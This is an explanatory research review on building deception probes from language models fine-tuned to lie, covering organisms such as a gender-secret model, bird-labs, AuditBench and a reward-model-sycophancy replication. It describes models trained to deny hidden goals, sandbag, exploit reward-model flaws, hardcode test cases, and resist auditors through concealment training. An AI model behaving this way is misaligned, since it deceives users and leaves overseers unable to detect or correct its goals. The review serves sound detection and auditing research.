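# Using models fine-tuned to deceive as a source of contrastive activation data

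## Why researchers train models to deceive before measuring their activations

A deception probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is deceiving the person it is talking to. Researchers want such probes because the text alone doesn't always show whether a model is being deceptive. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that give the same denial of the same hidden goal, although only one of them has the goal.

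To build a probe, researchers need both deceptive and honest answers, and they need to know which is which. One way to get them is to fine-tune a model (continue its training on a small, chosen set of examples) until it deceives in a way the researchers know in advance. They call the result a model organism. For example, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to answer every question as if the user were a particular gender, and to deny knowing the gender when the user asks. The version that treats its users as women replies: "I have no information about your gender and cannot determine it from our conversation."

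### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. In the Llama 2 chat model that Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, each activation has 5,120 numbers.

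A contrast set consists of two groups of inputs or answers that ought to differ only in the property of interest, here deception against honesty. The simplest thing to do with one is to average the activations in each group and subtract. The difference of means is a direction in activation space, and the dot product of any new activation with that direction gives it a score. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands:

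| Answer | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lie A | (5, 2) | 12 |
| Lie B | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Honest answer A | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Honest answer B | (0, 1) | 1 |

The activations average (3, 2) for lies and (1, 1) for honest answers. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 1), so an activation's score is twice its first number plus its second.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer on this direction. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order (the exception is lie B, which scores below honest answer A), so the AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Balanced accuracy also depends on a threshold, and is the mean of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. A threshold of 5.5 catches one of the two lies and passes both honest answers, so balanced accuracy is also 0.75. A threshold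 of 20 catches no lies, so balanced accuracy drops to 0.5 while AUROC stays the same. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) saw a similar gap in practice in *Did you lie?*, where they set thresholds on ordinary chat answers and one of their probes had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on model organisms.

A linear probe also scores activations by projecting them onto a direction, but the direction usually comes from logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the two groups. On these four points, a probe could do better than the difference of means. The second number is 2 for both lies and 1 for both honest answers, so a threshold of 1.5 on that number alone separates them perfectly.

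Whether that is useful depends on what the second number measures, and most of the argument about where to get deceptive data is about this question. If the number is high whenever the prompt contains an order to lie, the perfect probe detects those orders and will miss a model that lies without one. The difference of means has the same fault to a lesser degree, because it also gives the second number some weight.

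### Instructed, trained and spontaneous lies

In the prompted version of the gender case, the system prompt (text an operator places before the conversation) states that the user is a woman and instructs the model to use that fact but deny knowing it. Cooney and colleagues ran a prompted version alongside their trained one. In the trained version, the prompt contains neither the fact nor the instructions, because fine-tuning has put both into the model's weights.

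A spontaneous lie is one that nobody ordered or deliberately trained the model to tell. Chen and colleagues could read the user's gender from the activations of Llama 2, an ordinary chat model, with 94% accuracy on held-out synthetic conversations, though nobody had fine-tuned the model to track it. When they pushed the activations towards one gender or the other, the model's answers changed to match on 93% of 30 test questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. If such a model told a woman who asked that it could not tell her gender, and nobody had ordered or deliberately trained that denial, it might be a spontaneous lie. But being able to read gender from the activations does not settle whether the model was aware of it when it answered.

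| | Instructed | Trained | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the label | The prompt | The training data, plus a belief check | Someone's judgement of the answer |
| Who chose the lie | The author of the prompt | The trainer | Nobody |
| What else differs from the honest side | The instruction | The topic, or the effects of fine-tuning | Whatever set off the lie |

Instructed lies seem easiest to label because the experimenter wrote the instruction. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B and took the instructed labels directly from the system prompts. Labeling the spontaneous answers required a second language model as judge. On a sample of 120 answers, the judge agreed with a human rater 85% of the time about fabrications and 82% of the time about omissions.

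However, a model told to deceive may be playing a part rather than trying to deceive anyone, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a benchmark prompt that casts it as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. The model surrounded its lie with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as in fiction. The answer is certainly false within the story, but it is much less clear whether the model was trying to mislead anybody.

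When a model is trained to lie, researchers label its answers as lies based on what the training contained. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept a belief as instilled when the model does well on training text that it could fit only by treating the statement as true. The gender organism plausibly meets this standard, because the answers to all 500 of its core training questions depend on the user's gender. Still, researchers can know what the training contained without knowing what the model learned from it. A denial could be a reflex with no belief behind it, so the label needs a separate check.

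Spontaneous lies are the hardest to label. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, observe that even a model's answer to a harmless prompt cannot serve as the honest baseline, because that answer may itself be a lie. They instead used invented puzzles about who can contact whom, in which logic determines the right answer, and counted how often a model failed a long question and then got a simpler part of it right in the same conversation. They acknowledge that this inconsistency does not prove a lie, because the model may just have lost track of the reasoning in the harder question.

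Examples of spontaneous deception are also hard to find. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that models rarely deceive spontaneously, and they used games, pressure and disreputable personas to get deceptive answers. How rare it is depends on what counts as spontaneous deception. In Luikham's scenarios, which all gave the model some incentive to deceive, the judge's average score was about 50 out of 100 for omission and about 6 for fabrication. Wu and colleagues would probably not call those lies spontaneous, since the incentive came from the prompt.

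Training a model to deceive, rather than instructing it to, matters mainly if instructed lies look different inside the model from spontaneous ones. In Luikham's experiment, the two looked related but clearly not identical. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where 1 would mean the same direction and chance was about 0.01. A probe trained on spontaneous lies reached a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed ones, but training on instructed lies and testing on spontaneous ones gave 0.89 at best. When probes also had to name the type of deception, the one trained on instructed lies recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. The experiment covered one model, and another model wrote the scenarios.

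*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a worse result. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B over a mixed set of instructed and spontaneous lies. When the researchers tested the two kinds separately, the detector distinguished instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely distinguished spontaneous ones. The two studies' results differ in how much detection performance is lost, but in both, instructed lies are an imperfect stand-in for the lies a deployed probe would have to catch.

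Trained deception falls between prompted and spontaneous deception, because the model lies without being instructed to in the prompt, but a person still chose the lie. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, would stress that person's role. He compares a deceptive model to someone who reads out a misleading script and so misleads the listener using the scriptwriter's strategy. On this view, training can supply the script just as a prompt can, so experiments that plant a hidden behaviour by fine-tuning provide no evidence about whether models come up with deceptive strategies by themselves.

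For someone fitting a probe, it matters in practice whether the instruction to deceive is in the context, because the activations can then reflect it directly. The difference between prompted and fine-tuned models may be smaller than it looks, however. Cooney and colleagues trained their model organisms on answers that a model had first given under a secret-keeping system prompt, and they expect the results to retain some likeness to prompted behaviour. Calling fine-tuned deception "intermediate" describes who chose the lie, and doesn't imply that its activations fall halfway between those of the other two kinds.

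*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) uses the standard instructed contrast set, following a recipe from Goldowsky-Dill et al. The model reads the same statement twice, once after a system prompt that tells it to pretend to be an honest person and once after one that tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers drop the last five tokens, so that the activations come from "The blue whale is the...", before the claim becomes true or false. They then fit a logistic regression to the residual stream. The words of the answer are identical on both sides, which is the strength of the design, but the difficulty is that the two sides then differ only in the prompt.

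Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, layers, facts and token choices. The choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and no other single factor reached 3%. On one benchmark, the default prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while prompts about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the prompts capture an intention to deceive, and that different prompts suit different kinds of deception. The results are equally consistent with much of what each probe learns being specific to its prompt.

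A model trained to deceive needs no instruction to lie, which removes one confound, but the deceptive and honest activations can still differ in ways other than honesty. If researchers compare the gender organism's denials that it knows the user's gender with its honest answers about the user's age or hair colour, the two sides differ in topic. If they instead put the same question about gender to the original Gemma, which does not know the answer, the topic matches, but the two sides differ in everything that fine-tuning changed in the model. Cywiński and colleagues worried that fine-tuning on a few hundred narrow examples can leave a mark on the activations that makes the secret unrealistically easy to find, so they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat to dilute it.

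When lies are spontaneous, the experimenter doesn't control the honest or the deceptive examples. The direction can therefore reflect whatever led the model to lie in some scenarios and not in others. It can also reflect how the judge labels answers. Luikham's judge sometimes marked an answer as an omission because it left out a detail the user didn't need, and a direction built on such labels would partly track how complete an answer is.

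### Three uses of a model organism

Papers that combine organisms with probes can look alike and do quite different things.

The most direct way to use a model trained to deceive is to fit a direction to its activations as it tells the lies it was trained to tell. With a model trained to deny knowing the user's gender, researchers would ask about the user's gender, record the model's activations during the denial, and take the difference between these and its activations during honest answers.

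Researchers can also keep only the organism's text, paste its conversations into a different model as though that model had written the answers, and record the activations there. This avoids any changes fine-tuning made to the organism's activations, but a statement that was a lie for the organism may be true for the new model. The original Gemma, for example, was never taught the user's gender, so "I have no information about your gender" is true when Gemma processes it. Replaying text this way makes sense only when the statement is still false for the new model, either because the conversation contains the contrary fact or because the fact is common knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that labels for such statements do not depend on the model, which lets them reuse one dataset across many models.

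Something close to replay can work between closely related models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* scores the answers of a model in training using the original model's activations. As a check, the researchers refitted the detector on the activations of the model in training, and the rate of undetected deception stayed the same within error for both sizes of Llama they tried. That model was not deliberately trained to lie about a secret, so the check does not cover a case like the gender organism.

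Most published work instead uses the model organism to test a probe fitted on other data. Cooney and colleagues fit a new probe on each organism's activations, but the lies in the fitting data are instructed ones, for example about which country a famous city is in, and the trained lies appear only in the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise fit their probes on about 153,000 transcripts, some honest and some with a falsehood that the context gives away, and then test them on organisms that deny a hidden goal. Their best probe distinguished the lying denial from the honest one with an AUROC of 0.995. Cooney and colleagues suggest fitting detectors on a varied collection of organisms as future work.

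A high score of this kind is good evidence that the falsehoods in the fitting data and the organism's denials have something in common in the model's activations. It is not evidence about what a direction computed by subtracting the organism's own activations would represent. That direction might represent deception, the topic of gender, or the effects of fine-tuning. In *Telling FIBS*, a high score doesn't even establish that a single direction would be enough, because the best probe is a small transformer that reads six layers at once. A low score doesn't rule out a useful direction either, because a probe trained on lies the model was instructed to tell may miss the gender organism's denials entirely, while a direction computed from those denials might still detect them.

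## Which models to train and how they are trained

Before researchers can use a model organism in any of these ways, they have to choose a lie and a method for training the model to tell it. The choice of lie limits what can serve as the honest side of the contrast. The training method affects what else changes in the model and how easily the model reveals what it was trained to hide.

### The main families

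Cooney and colleagues list seven families of model organisms whose weights anyone can download and one whose developer keeps the weights private. The table groups these and adds quirky models and sleeper agents, two other designs that often come up in work on probes.

| Family | Trained behaviour | Basis of the label | Contrast it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | Wrong answers when the prompt contains a keyword | The keyword and the known right answer | The same question with and without the keyword |
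| Sleeper agents | Harmful behaviour when the prompt gives a certain date | The date | The same task under two dates |
| Password-locked and sandbagging models | Answers at a weaker model's level unless a password appears | The password and the gap in scores | The same problem with and without the password |
| Soft triggers | Poor answers when the prompt contains any of a family of phrases | The phrase and the gap in scores | The same question with a trigger phrase and an unrelated one |
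| Taboo | Hints at a secret word without ever saying it | The word that the hints identify | Talk about the secret word and about other words |
| Gender Secret | Assumes the user's gender and denies knowing it | Answers that depend on gender | Denials about gender and honest answers about age |
| Secret Side Constraint | Obeys an encoded instruction and denies being able to decode it | Output that follows the instruction | Denials and honest answers about the rest of the prompt |
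| Reward-model sycophancy | Exploits flaws in the system that scores its answers, and hides this | Exploitation of flaws left out of the fine-tuning examples | Denials of this goal and of goals it lacks |
| AuditBench | One of 14 hidden behaviours, which the model denies | Behaviour in test scenarios | Denials of its own behaviour and of the others |

In the first four families, a trigger switches the behaviour on or off, so one model can produce both sides of the contrast and the question can stay the same word for word. But the trigger appears on only one side. A probe that separates a quirky model's wrong answers from its right ones may only have learned to detect the keyword, and the same may be true of probes that detect sleeper agents. Password-locked models instead give poor answers by default and good ones when the password is present.

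Soft triggers make this shortcut harder. Researchers test the model with phrases that belong to the trigger family but did not occur in training, so a probe can't rely on one string, though it could still pick up whatever the phrases have in common. Cooney and colleagues trained the Maths Sandbagger with language as its trigger. It gets maths problems wrong in English and answers normally in any other language, so the English and foreign-language versions of a problem share their content but hardly any words. Cooney and colleagues instead test the model with questions about itself. Fifty are about its maths in English, where it should lie, and 50 control questions are about behaviour it doesn't have.

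A triggered behaviour also need not be a lie. A sleeper agent may insert a security hole into code without saying anything false about it. A password-locked model may only have learned to answer like a weaker model, and Cooney and colleagues advise against using model organisms whose lies could be reflexes of this kind.

Taboo has a related problem, because a model can hint at a word and refuse to say it without lying. Gender Secret is better in this respect because the model's denial is plainly false. Researchers have trained this behavior into several base models. In Secret Side Constraint, the secret is an instruction in the prompt, written in Base64 (a standard encoding that makes text look like random characters). The model obeys the instruction but has been fine-tuned to deny that it can decode it.

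*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of hidden goals. It trains Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. There are two ways of training in each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it, so the 14 behaviours produce 56 models.

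Some of these behaviours are deceptive in themselves, such as inventing citations, or writing code that only handles the test cases and presenting it as a complete solution. With others, like getting peppier as a conversation goes on, the model lies only when somebody asks about the behaviour.

Hidden goals allow a contrast between false and truthful answers that have nearly the same wording. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask each of their model organisms about the goal it has and about goals it lacks. It denies having any of them, and only the denial of its actual goal is false. The questions still name different goals, but pooling several organisms can balance out the topics, because a question that one organism answers falsely gets a truthful denial from another.

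### A goal that explains the lie

Developers often train chat models using a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit invented flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed flaw is that reward models score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, so the trained model adds chocolate where it doesn't belong. In a blind exercise, three of four teams of human auditors discovered the hidden objective.

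Marks and colleagues left some of the flaws out of the fine-tuning examples, and the model exploited those too. An earlier stage of training had included descriptions of these flaws, but the model was never trained on an answer that exploited them. This suggests the model had learned the aim of scoring well with the reward model, not just a list of habits. Cooney and colleagues consider this one of the strongest checks of belief in the literature.

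One of the invented flaws also gives the model a reason to lie. Reward models supposedly give extremely low scores to answers that attribute a model's behaviour to faulty training, so a model that aims for high scores should hide that aim. The gender organism has no comparable reason, and denies knowing the user's gender because it was trained on examples of that denial. The Haiku organism therefore looks more like the strategic deceivers people worry about. But Marks and colleagues also trained it directly to conceal its aim, so its denials don't show that it worked out the need for secrecy by itself.

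Outsiders cannot read Haiku's activations, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model organism on Llama 3.3 70B and released the weights and training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

### Transcripts, documents and preferences

The simplest way to train the model is supervised fine-tuning on transcripts, which raises the probability of each successive token in the assistant's answers, given the conversation so far. For AuditBench, a version of Claude Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote those answers. It played a character called PRISM-4 under a system prompt that described the behaviour and told it to deny having any hidden programming. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 3,000 conversations designed to bring it out, including some borderline cases, and added 3,000 ordinary ones. They fine-tuned Llama only on the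 assistant's side. Llama presumably learns some of Claude's phrasing along with the behaviour, so if the honest answers in a contrast set come from the original Llama, the two sets could differ in phrasing as well as honesty.

The second AuditBench method trains Llama on descriptions of the behaviour rather than examples of it. A language model writes 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. Llama is trained on these as ordinary text and then shows the behaviour when a system prompt tells it that it is PRISM-4. This seems closer to teaching the model a fact about itself than to training it to give a particular response. It also makes the secret easier to extract, perhaps because the training documents describe it thousands of times.

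Marks and colleagues trained Haiku on documents about the flaws, then on answers written under a system prompt, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers it produces itself. Reinforcement learning is hard to set up with open models, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the last two steps with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

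To get those pairs, they sampled six answers to each question. For four of them, a system prompt told the model to maximise its reward-model score and not to mention that it was doing so. They scored each answer by the number of flaws it exploited and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. They held out five of the roughly 50 flaws and tried to remove every example in which any of the five could apply.

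After DPO, the model exploited the held-out flaws more often than before. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone made the model exploit them less than it had after reading the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter may have let through some answers it should have removed. Suppose exploiting one held-out flaw means adding chocolate to recipes, and a few recipes without chocolate get past the filter. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy the whole answer, so it learns to leave the chocolate out. DPO trains the model only on the difference between two answers, so if neither recipe has chocolate, the model learns nothing about chocolate.

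If this explanation is right, supervised fine-tuning can accidentally teach a model exceptions to its goal. The Llama goal also seems shallower than the original. Researchers tested this by including a news article in the prompt that described a new reward-model preference. Training added 11 percentage points to the gap between how often Haiku followed that preference and how often it followed preferences attributed to other judges. In Llama, the increase was small, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

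Both teams then had to stop their models from revealing their aims. In the replication, Claude came up with ways to get the organism to admit its aim, and Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO to favour answers that hid the aim over answers that revealed it. Confessions fell to nearly zero. Before this stage, the model's answers attributed its odd habits to flaws in reward models, so it clearly had the information. Researchers can therefore compare a model's answers before and after it learned to conceal, which few organisms allow, although the comparison also picks up any other effects of the concealment training.

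AuditBench used a language model to rewrite confessions, removing anything revealing. It trained half of the model variants on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning, and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The KTO models confessed less.

### Distilling a prompted model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In prompt distillation, the teacher has a system prompt that the student doesn't see, and the student has to learn to behave as if it did. Cooney and colleagues built their organisms this way, in five stages:

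1. They write a system prompt that describes the hidden behaviour, when it should appear and how the model should respond to direct questions about it.
2. Claude generates about 2,000 questions, some that should bring out the behaviour and some that test its limits. Cooney and colleagues mix in trivia questions that the organism should answer normally.
3. The base model answers all of them with the system prompt in place. These answers, together with the reasoning before them, are called rollouts.
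4. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, makes small edits to bring the rollouts closer to the intended behaviour.
5. They delete the system prompt and fine-tune the base model on the edited rollouts.

The base models are Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, open models from Alibaba that write out their reasoning before they answer. The gender prompt instructs the model to state in its reasoning that it knows the user's gender and that its policy is to deny knowing it. It also instructs the model never to mention the system prompt, even in its reasoning. Seven behaviours on two models would make 14 organisms, but one did not lie consistently enough to be useful, which left 13.

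The base model writes most of its own training text, which is an advantage over using the AuditBench transcripts because fine-tuning should change the model's style less. GPT-5.5's edits may still add some of GPT-5.5's style.

### The bird-labs organism

Cooney and colleagues' organisms hold their goals in every conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues observe that a denial from one of these organisms is therefore always a lie, and that the same model never gives the same denial honestly. They trained an organism called bird-labs to fill this gap.

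The model's system prompt says that it answers questions about machine learning, and the last line gives the user's tier, "enterprise" or "free". When enterprise users ask about GPUs (the chips used to train and run AI models), the model steers them towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. It denies having this goal. With free users, it behaves like the original Qwen 3.6 27B, so the same denial is true.

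During training, the student's prompt contains only the user's tier. The teacher's prompt is the same for free users, but for enterprise users it also contains the hidden goal, a fact sheet about Bird Labs, an instruction to deny the goal under pressure, and a password that should make the model reveal it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues train the student to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its predictions and the teacher's. At each token, both models assign a probability to every possible next token, and the divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the teacher gives "Bird" a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.1, and all other tokens count as one alternative. The divergence is then

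0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76,

and it falls to zero as the student comes to match the teacher. Supervised fine-tuning on a written answer only tells the student which token came next. The KL objective also passes on how likely the teacher found the alternatives. It covers the whole of the assistant's turn, including the reasoning. For free users, where the two prompts are identical, it keeps the student close to the original model.

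The training data consist of 70% answers to GPU questions and 10% each of interrogations about hidden goals, conversations with the password, and machine-learning questions that have nothing to do with GPUs. The last group keeps the behaviour from spreading. Training runs for 2,048 steps of 16 examples each. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the organism on topics that training had not covered:

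| Behaviour | Enterprise users | Free users |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs on GPU questions | 158 of 159 | 0 of 159 |
| Reveals the goal when given the password | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Denies the goal under interrogation | 92 of 92 | 90 of 90 |
| Steers other questions towards Bird Labs | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 |

The denials make the organism valuable because the same weights produce denials of the same goal for both kinds of user, and these are lies only for enterprise users. The password results also show that the model can state the goal to enterprise users, so ignorance does not explain its denials to them.

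The contrast is still not perfect, because the line naming the tier differs. Subtracting the activations of honest free-tier denials from those of false enterprise-tier denials would also capture the model's response to the word "enterprise". Enterprise conversations in which the model truthfully denies having some other goal keep the tier fixed but change the topic. A direction that separates the lies from both kinds of honest denial would be more convincing than one tested against only one kind.

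### What the prompt may leave behind

Most of these routes rely on answers from a model that was instructed to deceive. Claude wrote the AuditBench transcripts under instructions to deny everything. In the replication of the Haiku organism, the answers that taught concealment came from a model whose system prompt told it to lie about its quirks. The instruction may still be represented in the fine-tuned model's activations even if the prompt is removed before fine-tuning, because one way for the model to produce the same text without the prompt is to recreate the internal state that the prompt caused. A direction fitted to such an organism could therefore represent following an instruction to deceive. KL distillation might make this more likely, because the student has to match the prompted model's probabilities as well as its words.

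Cooney and colleagues make edits that keep the organism from memorising the system prompt word for word, but they expect it to still resemble a prompted model. They add that real lying could arise at any stage of training, and that each stage might produce different internal representations.

However, one of their results suggests that distilled and prompted models do differ internally. A probe fitted on instructed lies reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on Qwen 3.5 27B with the gender system prompt in place. It did worse on the organisms that had learned the same behaviour, and Cooney and colleagues attribute the drop to fine-tuning. This doesn't establish that the trained lies are any closer to spontaneous ones, since fine-tuning could have shifted the activations in some unrelated way.

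The teacher's wording can also matter. The gender organisms reason with statements like "I know the user is male", whereas the Maths Sandbagger has learned to reason that it is "trained to" underperform. Hollinsworth and colleagues speculate that this wording is one reason their probes perform poorly on the Maths Sandbagger, with an AUROC of only 0.63. A model might treat "I was trained to do this" as a statement about its history rather than a goal.

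Training on documents relies less on instructed lies, because the model is never shown a demonstration. But the resulting models confess most readily, and the concealment training that fixes this reintroduces prompted answers. Researchers therefore seem to face a trade-off between a model that lies reliably and one whose lies don't derive from a prompt.

### How the training method changes auditing

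AuditBench makes it possible to compare different methods of training the same behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 try to find out what was wrong with each model. The agent could chat with the model, usually had one extra tool, and had to submit ten guesses at the end. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and they ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

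The average success rate across tools was highest for the document-trained models with supervised concealment training (51.3%) and lowest for the transcript-trained models with KTO (22.2%). The best tool prompted the model to continue many pieces of raw text without chat formatting. It worked more than 80% of the time on the document-trained models with either kind of concealment training, which makes sense because those models had learned their behaviour from raw text. Its advantage over the other tools was modest on the transcript-trained models and mostly disappeared on those trained with KTO.

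Tools that read or change activations showed a similar pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, made little difference on transcript-trained models with supervised concealment, and slightly lowered the average on both groups of KTO models. One possible reason for the gain on document-trained models is that documents about a single topic leave especially clear traces in the activations. Testing such a tool only on document-trained organisms would therefore overstate how well it works.

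One of these tools, an honesty vector, is closely related to deception directions. Sheshadri and colleagues computed it for each organism from the difference in activations between an honest and a dishonest reply, and added it to the activations to make the organism more truthful. An agent with this tool succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 35.5% for an agent that could only chat. The steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. Because the vector came from fixed replies, a direction fitted to the lies each organism was trained to tell might do better.

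A model that is easy to audit may still be hard for a lie detector. The auditing agent succeeds if it can name the behaviour, and it can often do so without catching the model in a lie. Flattery, for example, is visible in ordinary answers. A model that confesses helps an auditor but supplies few lies for a contrast set.

AuditBench also shows that fine-tuning can teach a model unintended behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their first batch of models for such behaviour and found that many answers ran on into an invented reply from the user. This fault appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, nearly all from KTO models. They traced it to the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran their experiments. In the worst affected model, the rate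 fell from 66.3% of answers to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms. A "deception" direction found by comparing the faulty models with the original Llama could have reflected this formatting bug.

### Choosing an organism

A model organism used to study deception directions should often make false statements. This makes Taboo less suitable, along with any sleeper agent that misbehaves without lying about it. For the AuditBench models, the data should include denials as well as examples of the hidden behaviour.

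The same weights should also give honest answers that closely match the lies. Bird-labs does this best of the organisms described here. It is also easy to imitate, since it needs only a second tier in the prompt and a teacher that has no secret in that tier. For organisms that always hold their goal, the next best honest answers are truthful denials of goals they don't have.

The choice of base model matters because if a model reports unreliably on itself before fine-tuning, its denials afterwards are hard to interpret. Cooney and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B, which had no hidden behaviour trained into it, about four of the AuditBench traits. It falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions, whereas the two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Much of the existing work, including AuditBench and the open replication of the Haiku organism, uses Llama 3.3 70B.

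Results from models trained in only one way are not enough to support a general claim. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which way best approximates a future model that hides its aims. The same advice applies to activation directions. If a direction fitted to distilled model organisms also works on organisms trained with documents and DPO, it is less likely to depend on the teacher's system prompt.

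The right model organism depends on the use. A close match between lies and honest answers matters most for fitting a direction, and researchers can use a model that sometimes confesses if they discard the confessions. Strong concealment and a goal that generalises matter more for testing a finished probe, which favours the reward-model sycophancy design. Most denials are unusable if researchers replay the transcripts through another model. The AuditBench models that hardcode test cases suit this use better, because the claim to have solved the problem is false whichever model makes it, and the evidence is in the code.

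## Checking that the model believes what it denies

When the gender organism denies knowing that its user is a woman, it may be lying, as its trainers intended. But training on many such denials may have convinced it that it doesn't know, or it may have learned a stock reply to questions about gender, with no belief either way. The text is the same in all three cases, but the activations belong on the deceptive side of a contrast set only in the first.

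Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. This is broader than everyday usage because it doesn't require an intent to mislead. However, the model has to hold that belief in the conversation where it makes the statement, whereas some earlier work counted a statement as a lie if the model showed the contrary belief in any conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a similar definition, which they call a "knowing falsehood", and note that such a statement can even be true if the model is wrong about the facts. Requiring the belief in the same conversation makes more sense for fitting a direction, since the activations come from one conversation and can only reflect what the model represents there.

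### Reflexes, beliefs and strategies

Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs because of what the other player will conclude. Smith and colleagues think a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the dog. They say much the same about password-locked models.

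One way to tell a habit from a strategy is to change what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, that suggests habit. This test is harder to apply to a model organism, because it is usually trained to persist in its denial under pressure. A gender organism that repeats its denial after the user has shown it to be false might be acting out of habit or deliberately persisting in a lie.

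Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. This works well for animals because we have a good idea of what they want and can infer what they believe from how they act. We are much less sure what a language model wants, if anything, and its only actions in an ordinary conversation are more statements. If it asserts something in one conversation and contradicts it in another, we can't tell from that which statement it believes.

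They had hoped that fine-tuning would get around these problems, but came to think it mostly doesn't. Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but may not change its beliefs. Training on documents can instil a belief, but checking whether it has done so requires the same methods as checking any other model's beliefs. They cite Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that this kind of training sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible. Training a model to conceal a belief also rules out asking the model, which is the easiest way to confirm that it holds the belief.

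Fine-tuning still helps, because the trainer can choose a belief that ought to affect many different answers. Smith and colleagues single out the gender organism as promising because a belief about the user's gender should influence translations and health advice as well as what the model says about itself.

### Detecting a lie in order to label it

To label a denial as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that a test set can therefore contain only lies that some method could detect. Nobody can label a lie that leaves no trace in the model's reasoning, behaviour or activations, so a detector's score on labelled lies may overstate how well it detects unlabelled ones. They also suspect that making a belief detectable by one method could make it easier for other methods to detect.

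The circularity matters less when the label and the detector rely on different evidence. For example, if a French translation reveals what the model believes about the user, and a probe is then applied to the model's denial in a separate conversation, the probe can still fail. A detector is much less likely to fail when it uses the same reasoning that the label was based on.

How much this check matters depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has this goal". Showing that the organism misbehaves and that the detector helps to catch it may be enough for the weak hope, but the strong hope requires evidence that the organism believes what it denies.

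### What can count as evidence

Cooney and colleagues sort the evidence for a belief into behavioural evidence, internal evidence and evidence from how the belief was instilled. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept a belief if it meets any one of three criteria: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model states it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or the model could only have done well in training by adopting it. The two schemes overlap, but Hollinsworth and colleagues have no criterion based on activations. That is sensible in a study of probes, because such a criterion would mean using one reading of the activations to judge another.

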